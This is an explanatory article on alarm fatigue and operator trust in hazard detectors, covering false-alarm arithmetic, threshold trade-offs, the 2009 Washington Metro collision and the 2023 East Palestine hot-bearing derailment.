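# Alarm fatigue and operator trust in AI hazard detection on railways and roads

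## What hazard alerts are and why most of them can be false

Alarm fatigue occurs when people who have received many false or needless alerts respond to new ones more slowly, less strongly or not at all. Railways, road authorities and station managers face this problem because they now rely on machines for much of their hazard detection. Cameras, radar units, infrared sensors and electrical circuits in the track detect stopped vehicles, overheated wheel bearings, people on the line and other dangers. The system then sends a message, called an alert, to an operator, who may be a control room worker, a railway analyst or a station employee and who must decide how to respond. Some systems use artificial intelligence (AI), typically a neural network trained on example images, to interpret the sensor's signal, while many others use a fixed rule.

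Operators can make two opposite mistakes. After many false alerts, they may ignore a real one. They may also become complacent, trusting the detector more than its record warrants and checking too little for hazards it misses. Both mistakes begin with how detectors produce alerts and with the arithmetic that explains why most alerts can be false.

### From sensor to action

Nearly all hazard detectors follow the same sequence. A sensor takes a reading, and software or circuitry turns it into a score that rises with the evidence for a hazard. If the score passes a set threshold, the system sends an alert. The operator checks the alert against any other available information, then acts on it or dismisses it. On a road, a radar unit may detect a stationary object in a live lane. A control room worker then turns a camera towards the spot, sees a broken-down car, closes the lane and sends a patrol.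 On a railway, an infrared sensor beside the track may read a high temperature on a passing wheel bearing, and an analyst then decides whether the crew should stop the train and inspect it.

The score for the bearing is a temperature, while the score from an AI camera is the output of a neural network, such as 0.83 for "person on the track". The later steps do not depend on where the score came from, so the same arithmetic applies to heat sensors and neural networks, and experience with one partly carries over to the other.

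The operator's check delays every later step of the response, because nobody can send the right help until someone has confirmed what happened. *Situational Awareness for Transportation Management* (Rindt, 2018), a review written for California's transport department, lists the department's phases of incident management as detection, verification, dispatch, response, clearance and the return to normal conditions. Rindt also cites an estimate that the likelihood of a second crash rises by roughly 2.8% for each minute that the first incident remains a hazard.

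### Four outcomes

Each time a detector checks for a hazard, there are four possible outcomes: a hit (hazard, alert), a miss (hazard, no alert), a false alarm (no hazard, alert) and a correct silence (no hazard, no alert). *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) uses the same four categories but calls the last one a correct rejection. Operators can also miss hazards, by overlooking them or dismissing true alerts, but "miss" here refers only to the detector's failure to send an alert.

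An invented example shows how the four relate. A road authority monitors 100 sites, and its detector checks each site every 30 seconds. That makes 2,880 checks per site each day, or 288,000 in total. Ten real incidents happen during the day, and for simplicity each counts as one check. The detector sends an alert for 90% of real incidents and for 0.1% of checks when nothing is wrong.

| | Hazard present | No hazard | Total |
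|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 hits | 288 false alarms | 297 |
| No alert | 1 miss | 287,702 correct silences | 287,703 |
| Total | 10 | 287,990 | 288,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real hazards for which the system sends an alert, here 9 out of 10. The false alarm rate is the share of hazard-free checks at which it sends one, here 288 out of 287,990, or 0.1%. Engineers quote these two figures because they describe the device. The operator, though, sees only the alerts, which are the top row of the table, so the positive predictive value matters more there. This is the share of alerts that are true, here 9 out of 297, or about 3%. The false discovery rate is the share that are false, here about 97%. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) point out in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that operators can learn from experience roughly how often an alert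 is true, but cannot observe the underlying technical rates in the same way.

The abbreviation FAR is used for two different measures. In Rindt's review it means false alarm rate, which is the number of false alarms divided by all the cases that an algorithm considered. When hazards are rare, this is almost the same as dividing by only the hazard-free cases. In weather forecasting it means false alarm ratio, which is the false discovery rate. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) uses the second meaning when it reports that 74% of United States tornado warnings over five years were false alarms. For the same day, the invented road detector has a FAR of 0.1% by the first definition and 97% by the second.

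Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because hazards are so rare. The detector is right at 99.9% of checks, but one that never gave an alert would be right at 99.997%.

### Why rare hazards make most alerts false

The formula for the positive predictive value (PPV) uses the detection rate h, the false alarm rate f and the base rate p, which is the share of all checked occasions when the hazard is present.

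PPV = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The term hp is the share of all checks that produce a true alert, and f(1 − p) is the share that produce a false one. In the example, p is 10 in 288,000, or about 0.000035. That makes hp about 0.000031 and f(1 − p) about 0.001, so only about 3% of alerts are true. Most alerts are false despite the high detection rate and low false alarm rate, because only ten checks involve a hazard and almost 288,000 do not.

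Detecting every incident, instead of nine in ten, would barely raise the share of alerts that are true: 10 of 298, or 3.4%. For half the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would need to fall. With 9 incidents detected, there could be no more than 9 false alarms in 287,990 hazard-free checks, a rate of about 0.003%. The authority would need a detector that gives a false alarm on one hazard-free check in 32,000 instead of one in 1,000, without finding any fewer incidents.

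The same device would produce a much higher share of true alerts where hazards were more common. If the network had 1,000 incidents a day instead of ten, about 76% of its alerts would be true. If a supplier tested it on video clips, half of them showing a hazard, 99.9% would be true. A trial on footage rich in incidents can therefore measure h and f accurately without showing the buyer what share of alerts will be true in the control room. This applies to AI as much as to older methods, since training and test collections commonly contain far more hazards per hour than a real road or railway.

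Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that although developers of in-car warnings had achieved high detection rates and low false alarm rates, the probability of a collision given an alarm could still be quite low, because collisions are so rare. Manzey and colleagues remark that systems in which fewer than half the alarms are true are much more common in the field than better ones. This is a general observation about alarm systems, not a count of road and rail detectors, but the rarity of collisions gives good reason to expect the same there.

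The number of false alerts also depends on how often the detector runs. Rindt relays a warning that an algorithm applied every six seconds has more opportunities for false alarms than one applied every minute, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare. At a constant f of 0.1%, the 100 sites would yield 144 false alerts a day with a check every minute and 1,440 with a check every six seconds. Real errors are less independent than this calculation implies, since a shadow that triggers one check may well trigger the next, and a system can merge the repeats into a single alert. For planning a control room, the number of false alerts per operator per shift is more useful than the rate per check.

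### What moving the threshold does

Requiring more evidence before sending an alert reduces false alerts, but it also makes the system miss more real hazards, because the scores from hazardous and hazard-free checks overlap. For example, a plastic sheet blowing across a railway may score higher than a person crouching in the dark, and then any threshold low enough to detect the person will also trigger an alert for the sheet.

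Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such cases, separates two properties of a detector. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the two sets of scores lie. The criterion is where the threshold is set. Dixon and colleagues call a setting liberal if it leans towards false alarms and conservative if it leans towards misses. Better sensors or software can raise sensitivity, but moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

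The invented detector illustrates the trade-off between missed incidents and false alerts. In the simplest version of the theory, both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, and d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of the curve, measured in standard deviations. With h at 90% and f at 0.1%, d′ is about 4.4. If the authority keeps the same detector and lowers the threshold until it catches 99% of incidents, the false alarm rate rises to about 2%. The detector then finds roughly one more incident a day but produces some 5,900 false alerts, or one every 15 seconds. If the authority instead raises the threshold until half the alerts are true, false alerts fall to about six a day, but the detector finds only six of the ten incidents. Real scores seldom follow these curves, so the exact figures mean little, but lowering the threshold to catch more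 incidents always brings more false alerts.

A detector that waits for more readings before it sends an alert can be more certain that the hazard is real, but a stopped car stays in the lane unreported while it waits. Rindt cites work from 1999 on road algorithms whose thresholds guaranteed a false alarm rate of 2% or less. They took six to eight minutes on average to detect an incident, which was slower than other channels of communication.

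Designers usually set the threshold low because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm, according to Wickens and Colcombe (2007) in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. When a person is on the track, that assumption seems plainly right for a single check. Wickens and Colcombe object that designers do not always realise how a high false alarm rate affects operators, who may begin to ignore the alerts. If they do, the low threshold no longer provides the intended protection.

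### False alerts and nuisance alerts

Some alerts, called nuisance alerts, are correct but useless to the person who receives them. A camera may detect a stationary vehicle that is the road authority's own maintenance truck in a lane already closed, or a person beside the track who is a worker with permission to be there. In these cases the detector works properly, but the system lacks information about the situation or sends the alert to the wrong person.

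It is not always clear whether an alert was false. In *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a thesis on in-car collision warnings, Jones classes alerts as unnecessary if a sensor error falsely identifies a hazard or if the surroundings change so that a real hazard is no longer a threat. If a car stops on the hard shoulder and drives off before the operator has turned the camera, the alert belongs to the second group, but an operator who finds an empty road may well log it as false. Trainor and colleagues found that members of the public differed widely in what they meant by a false alarm. Published figures for road and rail detectors have the same uncertainty because they depend on someone's decision about what counts as false.

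Both kinds of alert interrupt operators without requiring action, so the difference may have little effect on operators' patience. It matters a lot to engineers, because the two kinds need different fixes. A better neural network will reduce false alerts, but it will keep reporting the maintenance truck, perhaps more reliably than before, until someone connects the detector to the roadworks schedule.

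### Compliance, reliance and reasonable distrust

The effect of false alerts on people is usually called the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable *The Boy Who Cried ‘Wolf’*, in which a young shepherd calls the villagers out several times for fun and they ignore him when real wolves come. Researchers on warnings generally trace the idea in their field to Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984), a book on the psychology of false alarms with chapters on how the pacing of warnings and the probability of the threat influence the effect. Unlike the shepherd, who lied, a hazard detector produces false alerts because hazards are rare and because somebody set its threshold low to avoid misses.

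Operators may ignore alerts, but they also respond to the absence of alerts. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alert as if the hazard were real, from reliance, which is acting as if there were no hazard because the detector has given no alert. Control room workers comply when they close a lane as soon as an alert appears, and rely on the detector when they stop scanning the camera pictures because no alert has come.

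Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that, in principle, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. Experiments suggest that people do not fully separate the two, and that false alerts can weaken reliance as well as compliance.

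On the invented network, 3% of alerts are true, while silence is correct at all but one of 287,703 checks. The second figure makes the detector look better than it is, because hazards are so rare that almost any silence is correct. The detector still misses one incident in ten, and an operator who relied completely on silence would leave those incidents for a passing driver or a patrol to find. The detection rate is therefore a better guide to how far an operator can rely on silence.

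Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argue that an operator's trust is well placed when it matches what the automation can do. They call this match calibration. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They add that good trust is specific. An operator may rightly trust alerts from one camera but doubt those from another that faces the low evening sun, or trust alerts for stopped lorries but doubt those for debris. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly than Meyer does, for any dependence on automation, but their standard applies to both of his categories.

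By that standard, ignoring a poor detector can be reasonable. Manzey and colleagues describe a purely rational operator who knows how often alerts are true and how bad each kind of mistake is. This operator would respond to every alert if the positive predictive value were above some cut-off and to none if it were below, although real people often do neither. The cut-off depends heavily on what a response involves. In the example, the detector gives 297 alerts and catches nine incidents, which is 33 alerts per incident caught. Glancing at a camera picture 33 times is a small effort to find a car stopped in a live lane, but a railway may decide that finding one failing bearing doesn't justify stopping a train 33 times.

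Operators who can check an alert against other evidence, which Manzey and colleagues call alarm validity information, have a third option besides obeying or ignoring it. Checking takes time away from other work, however. An operator with good reason to ignore alerts in general will eventually ignore a true one, and the hazard is no less dangerous because ignoring the alert was reasonable. Telling staff to be more vigilant does not change the alerts' positive predictive value.

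### Fatigue and overload

An unanswered alert does not prove alarm fatigue, because the operator may have had too many alerts to handle. This overload can happen however much the operator trusts the alerts. Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from the behaviour that may follow from it, noting that operators sometimes trust automation and intend to use it but lack the time.

If each alert in the invented network takes two minutes to check, 297 alerts need about ten hours of work spread over a day, which one person on duty at all times could manage. The lower threshold, with its 5,900 false alerts, would need at least eight people on duty around the clock. A lone operator would leave most of those alerts unanswered on the first morning, before having time to lose trust in them. A snowstorm that stranded hundreds of cars could also produce more alerts than one operator could check, even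 if all of them were true.

In a control room's records, overload should show up in the busiest hours and affect responses to reliable and unreliable detectors alike, whereas fatigue should persist when the room is quiet and be worst for the least reliable detectors. Fewer false alerts would help with both, but more staff would relieve only the overload, since a second operator who sees the same 3% of alerts come true has the same reason to doubt the next one.

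## Ignored track-circuit alarms on the Washington Metro, 2009

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into the back of another that had stopped near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train. The signalling had failed to detect the stationary train, as it had failed to detect almost every train at that spot for five days. The control centre's computer raised alarms about such failures, but it produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week and deleted each one after a minute if nobody responded. Electrical circuits in the rails detected the trains and fixed rules produced the alarms, without any AI. The fullest account is *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the accident report of the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

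### How a track circuit lost a train

The Metro had about 3,000 track circuits, each covering one section of line. A transmitter at one end of the section feeds a coded audio-frequency signal into the rails, and a receiver at the other end picks it up. While the signal is strong enough, the receiver holds up a relay, an electrically operated switch, and the section counts as empty. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal from the receiver. The relay drops, and the section counts as occupied. Engineers call this design fail-safe because a broken wire or a dead transmitter also makes the relay drop, so such faults stop trains needlessly instead of hiding trains from the system.

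The signalling also sends speed commands through the rails, but only in sections that count as occupied. A train that receives no command defaults to 0 mph and slows down.

Near Fort Totten, a spurious signal kept the relay for B2-304, a 738-foot section of track, energized, which indicated that the section was empty. On 17 June a crew had replaced the device that fed the signal into the rails, and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% before the circuit would register an empty section. At that setting, the transmitter's transistors produced bursts of unwanted oscillation in step with the coded signal. The bursts reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack rather than the rails, so a train on the track could not divert them. In later tests the fault disappeared at both 30% and 60% power.

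For five days, trains lost their speed commands on entering B2-304, coasted into the next section and carried on normally once that section's circuit detected them. On the afternoon of the 22nd, train 214 was following another train closely and entered at only about 25 mph. It stopped with its full length inside the section. At 4:57:20 p.m. the signalling began sending 55 mph commands to train 112 behind it, which was running in automatic mode and accelerated. The trains collided about 48 seconds later. A curve and a fence had hidden the stationary train. The driver of train 112 applied the emergency brake, but the NTSB concluded that she had no time to stop once the other train came into full view.

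### Two alarms with the same priority

The operators in this case were controllers, who normally worked in pairs at three consoles. Their computer system, Advanced Information Management (AIM), showed each section of track as a rectangle, grey for empty and red for occupied. It also compared neighbouring sections and raised an alarm when the pattern did not fit a moving train.

| | "Failed occupied" | "Failed vacant" |
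|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The circuit reports a train, but the software infers there is none | The circuit reports no train, but the software infers there is one |
| Symbol on the map | Red icon | White icon |
| Danger if correct | Trains stop needlessly | A following train may hit a hidden one |
| Alarms per week | About 5,000 | About 3,000 |
| Priority | Minor | Minor |

A major alarm stayed on the screen until a controller acknowledged it and someone, usually at the maintenance desk in the same centre, deleted it. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. The coloured icon remained after the message disappeared, but it returned to normal as soon as the circuit seemed to be working.

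The Metro had classed both alarms as minor because so many came from "bobbing" circuits, which flicker from empty to occupied and back with no train near. One bobbing circuit could set off a cascade of both kinds. About 100 of the 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms, so repairing them would have removed much of the alarm load. Any network of detectors can have the same imbalance, and counting alerts per device is an easy way to find it.

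The two kinds of alarm together averaged one every 76 seconds, day and night, across the three consoles. Many were nuisance alerts, in which the circuit really was misreporting but the controller could not repair it. Others were false, because flickering circuits could lead the software to infer a train that did not exist. The weekly counts do not separate these cases from real trains that the circuits had stopped detecting, so nobody can tell from them what share of the failed-vacant alarms marked a real danger.

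AIM also had a filter to remove falsely detected trains. If all signs of occupancy under a train disappeared for 30 seconds, the software removed the train from the map without an alarm. It removed more than 1,000 of these "ghost trains" a week, and on 22 June it removed train 214, which was real. The NTSB's reconstruction of the controllers' screens from stored data shows that at 4:57:19 a white icon marked the section train 214 had just left, while B2-304, which contained the whole train, looked empty. Twenty seconds later, the train disappeared from the map. An AI camera system that discards brief or interrupted detections to reduce false alerts could similarly discard detections of a real person.

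### What the controllers could have done

The NTSB considered whether controllers could have prevented the collision by acting on the alarms of the previous five days. It found that nobody could reasonably have expected them to realise that a collision was coming, or to alert either driver. The Metro's requirements for responding to these alarms were unclear, and the icons' return to normal hid how serious the faults were. The NTSB wrote that the number of alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers.

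The map was also not meant to prevent collisions. Controllers relied on the automatic signalling to keep trains apart and could not change the speed commands it sent. A controller who noticed train 214 vanish from the map would have had less than a minute to work out what had happened and radio a driver. The realistic chance to prevent the collision was in the days before, when someone could have taken the circuit out of service.

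### Habit, display and management

The controllers' desensitisation looks more like alarm fatigue than any other part of the accident does, but the NTSB inferred it from the number of alarms and did not measure how controllers responded to them. Habituation is likely, but the outcome does not depend on it, because a controller on a first shift would have had the same unclear duties and disappearing messages.

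There is stronger evidence of habituation among the drivers. Based on the usual timetable, more than 1,000 trains crossed B2-304 in those five days, and almost all of them lost their speed commands there. Investigators found no record of any driver reporting it. Brief losses were common across the system, and drivers assumed they were the normal effect of a train ahead.

The display would have misled even a rested and attentive controller. It gave the same priority to alarms for faults that stop trains and for faults that leave trains undetected, and then cleared both. It also showed no running total of alarms. If B2-304 produced an alarm each time it failed to detect a train, as the NTSB's account implies, it generated roughly 1,000 in five days, a third of the failed-vacant alarms the whole network normally produced in a week. A list of the worst circuits would very probably have shown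 it near the top.

Managers had chosen those priorities, however, and maintenance staff already knew that the circuit was faulty. The crew that installed the new part telephoned the maintenance desk just before 6 a.m. on 17 June to say that B2-304 was bobbing. The desk opened a work order at 6:50, but nobody acted on it before the crash. Managers reviewed faults with an incident ticket, and this one had none. Over the same five days, staff completed nine other repairs, mostly on faults that prevented controllers from setting routes. A second crew saw the circuit bobbing on 18 June but left it in service because it had passed a routine test. The installation crew's supervisor told investigators that "the mentality now is move trains".

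By then B2-304 had been bobbing on and off for 18 months. An earlier work order had stayed open for seven months in 2008, and its entries did not record what anyone had done to fix the problem. A controller who reported the bobbing in June 2009 would have told the maintenance desk nothing new. The desk would not have known that trains were going undetected, but the alarm system made that hard for controllers to see.

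Management therefore explains the most, since it accounts for both the display and the neglected repair. The NTSB's formal findings support this. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the failed circuit equipment and the Metro's failure to adopt a better test throughout the system. It listed the lack of a safety culture and poor maintenance and monitoring of train control among the contributing factors. It did not list inattention by controllers as a cause or a contributing factor, and it thought the low priority managers gave such faults had probably influenced how technicians, controllers and drivers responded to them.

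### The near-collisions at Rosslyn

The Metro had nearly had the same accident four years earlier. On 7 June 2005 a controller misrouted a train at Rosslyn station, and others queued in the tunnel behind it. One stopped in a section whose circuit did not detect it. The driver of the next train saw it and stopped about 50 feet short. When the queue moved up, this second train stopped in the same section and also went undetected, and a third stopped about 20 feet behind it. An hour and a half later, signal engineers learned of the danger by chance when one of them overheard a remark about emergency braking.

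The engineers immediately limited that stretch to one train at a time and later replaced every part of the circuit, but they never found the cause. One of them kept the old parts in his office, and when investigators tested them in 2009, they found the same kind of oscillation as at Fort Totten. Stored data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least October 1988.

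The 2005 inquiry showed that a dangerous circuit could pass the routine test. Technicians laid a shunt, a connection that imitates a train's axle, across the rails near the transmitter, but a faulty circuit might detect a shunt there and miss one in the middle. A bulletin of 19 June 2005 therefore required a second shunt at the midpoint. After the crash, the NTSB interviewed five technicians and one supervisor, none of whom knew of the bulletin. The leader of the installation crew recalled testing B2-304 at three points, but the NTSB's tests suggest that none was in the middle, because the circuit consistently missed a shunt there. The NTSB concluded that the test required by the 2005 bulletin would have exposed the fault in time.

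Engineers also wrote a program, the loss-of-shunt tool, to search AIM's stored data for trains that the track circuits had stopped detecting. A four-car train cannot clear one section within three seconds of entering the next, so if a section shows empty sooner than that, its circuit has probably stopped detecting the train. The rule still produced some false reports, but it looked for the dangerous fault instead of every misbehaving circuit. Engineers ran the program weekly for about a year, then passed it to the maintenance department and recommended a monthly run. Some managers said the runs had continued, but a superintendent who looked for records found none.

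### Alarms for lost trains

Three weeks after the collision, the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation that the Metro analyse track data in real time and generate alerts when the system stopped detecting a train. Unlike the old alarms, these alerts were to lead to a definite action, either stopping trains immediately or restricting their speed.

The Metro began running the loss-of-shunt tool twice a day, with an engineer reviewing each report within two hours. These checks could find a faulty circuit but were too slow to protect a train that the system had just stopped detecting. In November 2009, the Metro began testing automatic warnings that reached an on-call engineer within minutes. To reduce false alarms, it planned to use each train's length and possible acceleration to check whether the train could fit into the sections shown as occupied. It also considered having the system cut speed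 commands automatically, which would have removed the controller from the response but required extensive design and testing.

Slides from the American Public Transportation Association (APTA) show a design of this kind built on AIM data. The software scores each event by how much of the train's expected occupancy is missing. Only severe events set off a strobe light and siren in the control centre. Engineers, who can order repairs, receive charts of the lost trains by e-mail so that they can see the pattern.

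The NTSB closed its real-time recommendation in 2012, along with one calling for a programme to remove the faulty type of equipment, according to METRO Magazine's *D.C. Metro completes 5 NTSB recs* (2012). In 2018 it closed the last recommendation from the crash, after the Metro withdrew its oldest and weakest cars, according to WTOP's *Metro closes final safety recommendation tied to deadly 2009 crash* (2018). Closure means that the NTSB accepted the Metro's action, but it is not evidence that controllers were seeing fewer alarms.

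The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), which now oversees the Metro's safety, audited the control centre in 2024 and 2025. The auditors found that AIM alarms still differed from one controller's desk to another and that the Metro did not train staff to arrange their alarm screens, according to Railway Age's *WMSC Issues Audit of Metrorail’s Control Center and Rail Operations*. The control centre still used AIM in spring 2026, as WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection ATP Cut Out Inspection* (2026) shows.

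## Hot-bearing detectors on US freight railways and the East Palestine derailment

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, about a minute and a half after a trackside detector measured a dangerously hot wheel bearing. Another detector, 19 miles earlier, had measured an unusual temperature in the same bearing and sent an alert to an analyst, who did not see it. Thirty-eight cars left the track, three tank cars carrying hazardous materials broke open, and about 2,100 residents had to leave their homes for five days, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024). The detectors used infrared sensors, and the alerts came from fixed limits and simple comparisons between readings, without AI. The railway's rules did not require the train to stop even if the analyst had read the alert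 at once, so the unseen alert explains less of the derailment than it seems to, as with the neglected alarms on the Washington Metro.

### What an infrared detector measures

Each end of a freight car's axle turns inside a roller bearing, in which steel rollers run between an inner ring on the axle and an outer ring called the cup. Damage inside the bearing causes friction, and the resulting heat degrades the grease, which increases the friction. Eventually the bearing seizes, the end of the axle fails and the car loses its support, a failure railway engineers call a burn-off.

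More than 6,000 hot-bearing detectors, also known as hot-box detectors, stand beside US tracks. They scan the underside of each passing bearing and subtract the air temperature from the reading. Limits and readings below are therefore in degrees above air temperature, unless stated otherwise. A healthy bearing normally runs 20–25°F above air temperature.

The sensor measures only the outside of the cup, which can stay fairly cool while parts inside become extremely hot. Tarawneh, Maldonado and colleagues, in *A Vibration Energy Approach Used to Identify Temperature Trending*, describe a case in which three neighbouring rollers ran at 232°C (450°F) while the cup stayed at 88.5°C (191°F). The reading also depends on where the sensor points. Tarawneh, Aranda and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation into wayside hot-box detector efficacy and optimization*, compared infrared readings with thermometers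 mounted on the bearings, in the laboratory and on a train that passed 21 detectors. Scanning position significantly affected the readings, and their earlier work had shown that the error grew as the bearing got hotter.

A bearing can also fail between detectors. In an older Federal Railroad Administration test of bearings that railways had removed for overheating, the fastest-heating one warmed by 12.8 degrees a minute. At that rate, a bearing would heat up by about 190 degrees in the 15 minutes a train takes to cover ten miles at 40 mph. The 2019 paper by Tarawneh and colleagues cites a bearing that failed within 96 seconds of passing a detector that gave no alert. It also cites 151 defective bearings that detectors in the United States and Canada missed between 2009 and 2018, all of which led to derailments.

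### Comparing bearings and following trends

Speed, load, braking and sunshine all warm healthy bearings, so a single temperature limit is a crude test. Railways therefore also compare each bearing with others on the same train. Union Pacific began doing this in 2002 with a statistic called a K-value, which uses the quartiles of the train's readings to measure how far one bearing departs from the rest.

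A common statistic of this type takes the amount by which a reading exceeds the upper quartile and divides it by the gap between the upper and lower quartiles. Suppose the middle half of a train's bearings read between 20°F and 30°F. A bearing at 60°F is 30 degrees above the upper quartile, and the gap is 10, so it scores 3. If hot weather adds 20 degrees to every reading, the score is still 3, although the bearing is now closer to any fixed limit.

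A trend rule uses readings of the same bearing from several detectors. Canadian National staff have tracked suspect bearings by hand since April 1997, and MxV Rail (2002), the US rail industry's research centre, credited the railway's detector network with significantly fewer hot-bearing alarms and burn-offs. *Sophisticated Alarming Potential of Hot Box Detectors* (Cummings and Tournay, 2003) mentions a railway that cut burn-offs by two thirds and hot-bearing alarms by one third after it began tracking suspect bearings. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may account for part of the improvement.

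Cummings and Tournay also tested the idea on stored data from 20 trains, each with one bearing that a railway had removed as suspect. They traced the bearings back through 409 detector readings. They compared two rules already in use, A and B, with a new rule that they could set to match the detection rate of either. They then linked the detectors, so that a rule flagged a bearing only if the bearing had exceeded the limit at two or more of the last five detectors.

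| Rule | Detection rate, single reading | Healthy bearings flagged per train, single reading | Detection rate, two of five readings | Healthy bearings flagged per train, two of five readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 0.23 | 37% | 0.23 |
| New rule, set to match A | 34% | 0.17 | 40% | 0.11 |
| B | 51% | 2.04 | 60% | 1.64 |
| New rule, set to match B | 51% | 0.96 | 56% | 0.50 |

The figures are per detector site for a train of 1,000 bearings. Linking the detectors raised the detection rate of every rule and reduced false flags in three of the four cases. A second reading can do both because it adds information, which a change of threshold does not. The detection rates look low because they include readings taken long before the bearing deteriorated. Shortly before removal, the linked rules found 90% to 100% of the suspect bearings.

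However, every train in the test had a suspect bearing, whereas few do in normal traffic. If one train in 1,000 had one, the new rule in the bottom row would flag nearly 900 healthy bearings for each suspect one at a given detector. A rule that requires two unusual readings also works only if the bearing lasts until the second.

### Norfolk Southern's two routes for alerts

When a Norfolk Southern detector measured a bearing at more than 200°F above ambient temperature, an automated voice warned the train crew by radio, and an electronic message went to the railway's Advanced Train Control desk. The railway classed all other alerts as "non-critical" and sent them only to the desk, where an analyst decided whether to contact the crew.

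The table combines the Federal Railroad Administration's account with the railway's criteria as quoted in *The 65-Degree Question*, a commentary in the magazine Railway Age by Keppen, a retired rail union officer.

| Alert | Trigger | Sent to | Response under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | More than 200°F above ambient | Crew and desk | Remove the car from the train |
| Warm bearing | Over 170°F and up to 200°F above ambient | Desk | Stop and inspect |
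| Differential | 115°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of the axle | Desk | Stop and inspect |
| Trend (code 853) | Rising over several detectors | Desk | Inspect; analyst contacts the crew and e-mails the operations centre |
| Spike (code 953) | One elevated reading | Desk | Monitor, contact the crew and e-mail the operations centre; no inspection required |

The rules set no deadline for acting on the two coded alerts and no procedure for passing an alert to someone else if the analyst did not respond.

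No federal regulation covered the detectors, so each of the six largest freight railways chose its own rules for spotting a trend. A 2019 paper by Tarawneh and colleagues describes one common set of criteria, under which a bearing triggers an alert if it is 170°F above ambient or 95°F hotter than the other bearing on its axle. Norfolk Southern's lower temperature limit was also 170°F above ambient, but its limit for the difference between the two bearings was 115°F.

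One analyst covered the entire network from home on a 12-hour shift. He told investigators he had no formal breaks for meals or the bathroom and would run to get his lunch and hurry back, according to PBS's *Norfolk Southern botched call to blow open vinyl chloride tanks*.

### The readings on 3 February 2023

The train passed 11 detectors in the last six hours before it derailed. The failing bearing was on the 23rd car.

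| Time (p.m.) | Detector | Reading above ambient | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:45–7:13 | Eight detectors, LaCarne to Rootstown | 21–44°F | None |
| 7:47 | Sebring | 38°F | None |
| 8:13 | Salem | 103°F | Spike alert to the desk |
| 8:52 | East Palestine | 253°F | Absolute alert to crew and desk |

The Sebring reading was not a warning sign, since the same bearing had read 44°F five hours earlier. By Salem, 26 minutes later, the reading had risen 65 degrees. A security camera on a nearby building filmed fire and sparks coming from the passing bearing, and another camera filmed the bearing glowing at New Waterford at 8:46. The railway did not own the cameras or have access to the footage.

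When the Salem alert arrived, the analyst was dealing with absolute alerts on three other trains, and he told the Federal Railroad Administration that he had not noticed it. This fits overload better than alarm fatigue, because the other alerts were more urgent and nothing in his account suggests that he had learned to ignore spike alerts. Norfolk Southern's detectors stopped trains 618 times in 2022, fewer than twice a day on average, so three such alerts at once were probably unusual, and staffing for the average day would not have covered them.

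Accounts differ on what the analyst should have done with the alert. The Federal Railroad Administration lists contacting the crew among the required steps, though with no time limit. PBS reported that the railway's rules would have called for no action after only one elevated reading. In both accounts the train did not have to stop, so an analyst who saw the alert and followed the rules could have kept watching for the next reading, which came from East Palestine.

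The radio warning reached the crew 34 seconds after the car passed the detector, and the train derailed 64 seconds later. The engineer was already braking for a red signal.

### How many stops and removals were needless

Norfolk Southern's detectors took 2.2 billion bearing readings in 2022, according to company figures that Railway Age published in an editor's note to Keppen's commentary. Crews stopped trains 618 times in response to the detectors, and analysts following trends in the readings had trains stopped another 876 times. Together, that is about one stop for every 1.5 million readings.

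Of the 618 detector stops, 84 led the crew to remove a car with an overheated bearing. In another 181, the crew dealt with damaged equipment, and in the remaining 353, the crew resolved the problem and the train went on. Counting all 534 of these other stops as false alarms would be wrong, because the figures do not show what the crews found. A sticking brake, for example, can heat a wheel and bearing and still need attention.

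Of the 876 stops prompted by trend analysis, 158 (18%) led to the removal of a car, and 308 (35%) led to an inspection that found nothing wrong. The published figures don't explain the other 410, so at least about a third of trend stops were needless by the railway's own description. The number of removals covers only the bearings that staff caught, so it can't show how many they missed. The editor nonetheless took the small number of removals among billions of readings as a sign of a safe railway.

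Writers on hot-bearing detectors often cite a different figure, that nearly 40% of removed bearings turn out to have no defect. In their vibration paper, Tarawneh and colleagues attribute it to data that Amsted Rail, a bearing manufacturer, collected from 2001 to 2007. They describe it there as the average share of all "bearing removals" that were "non-verified", meaning that inspectors took the bearing apart and found none of the usual causes of failure. In their 2019 paper, they describe it as the non-verified share of bearings that railways removed after hot-box detectors flagged them. They cite no published dataset in either paper that would settle which description is right. The figure is also about twenty years old and covers removals, so it cannot be used as the false discovery rate of present-day alerts.

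A detector may also have been right about the heat when the result is "non-verified". The vibration paper argues that rollers in a healthy bearing can slip out of line, rub, heat the bearing and later realign themselves. In one laboratory test, two bearings on the same axle warmed by 24°C (43°F) in 50 minutes, even though a normal bearing sat between them. A detector that reports such a rise is correct, even if a workshop later finds nothing to repair.

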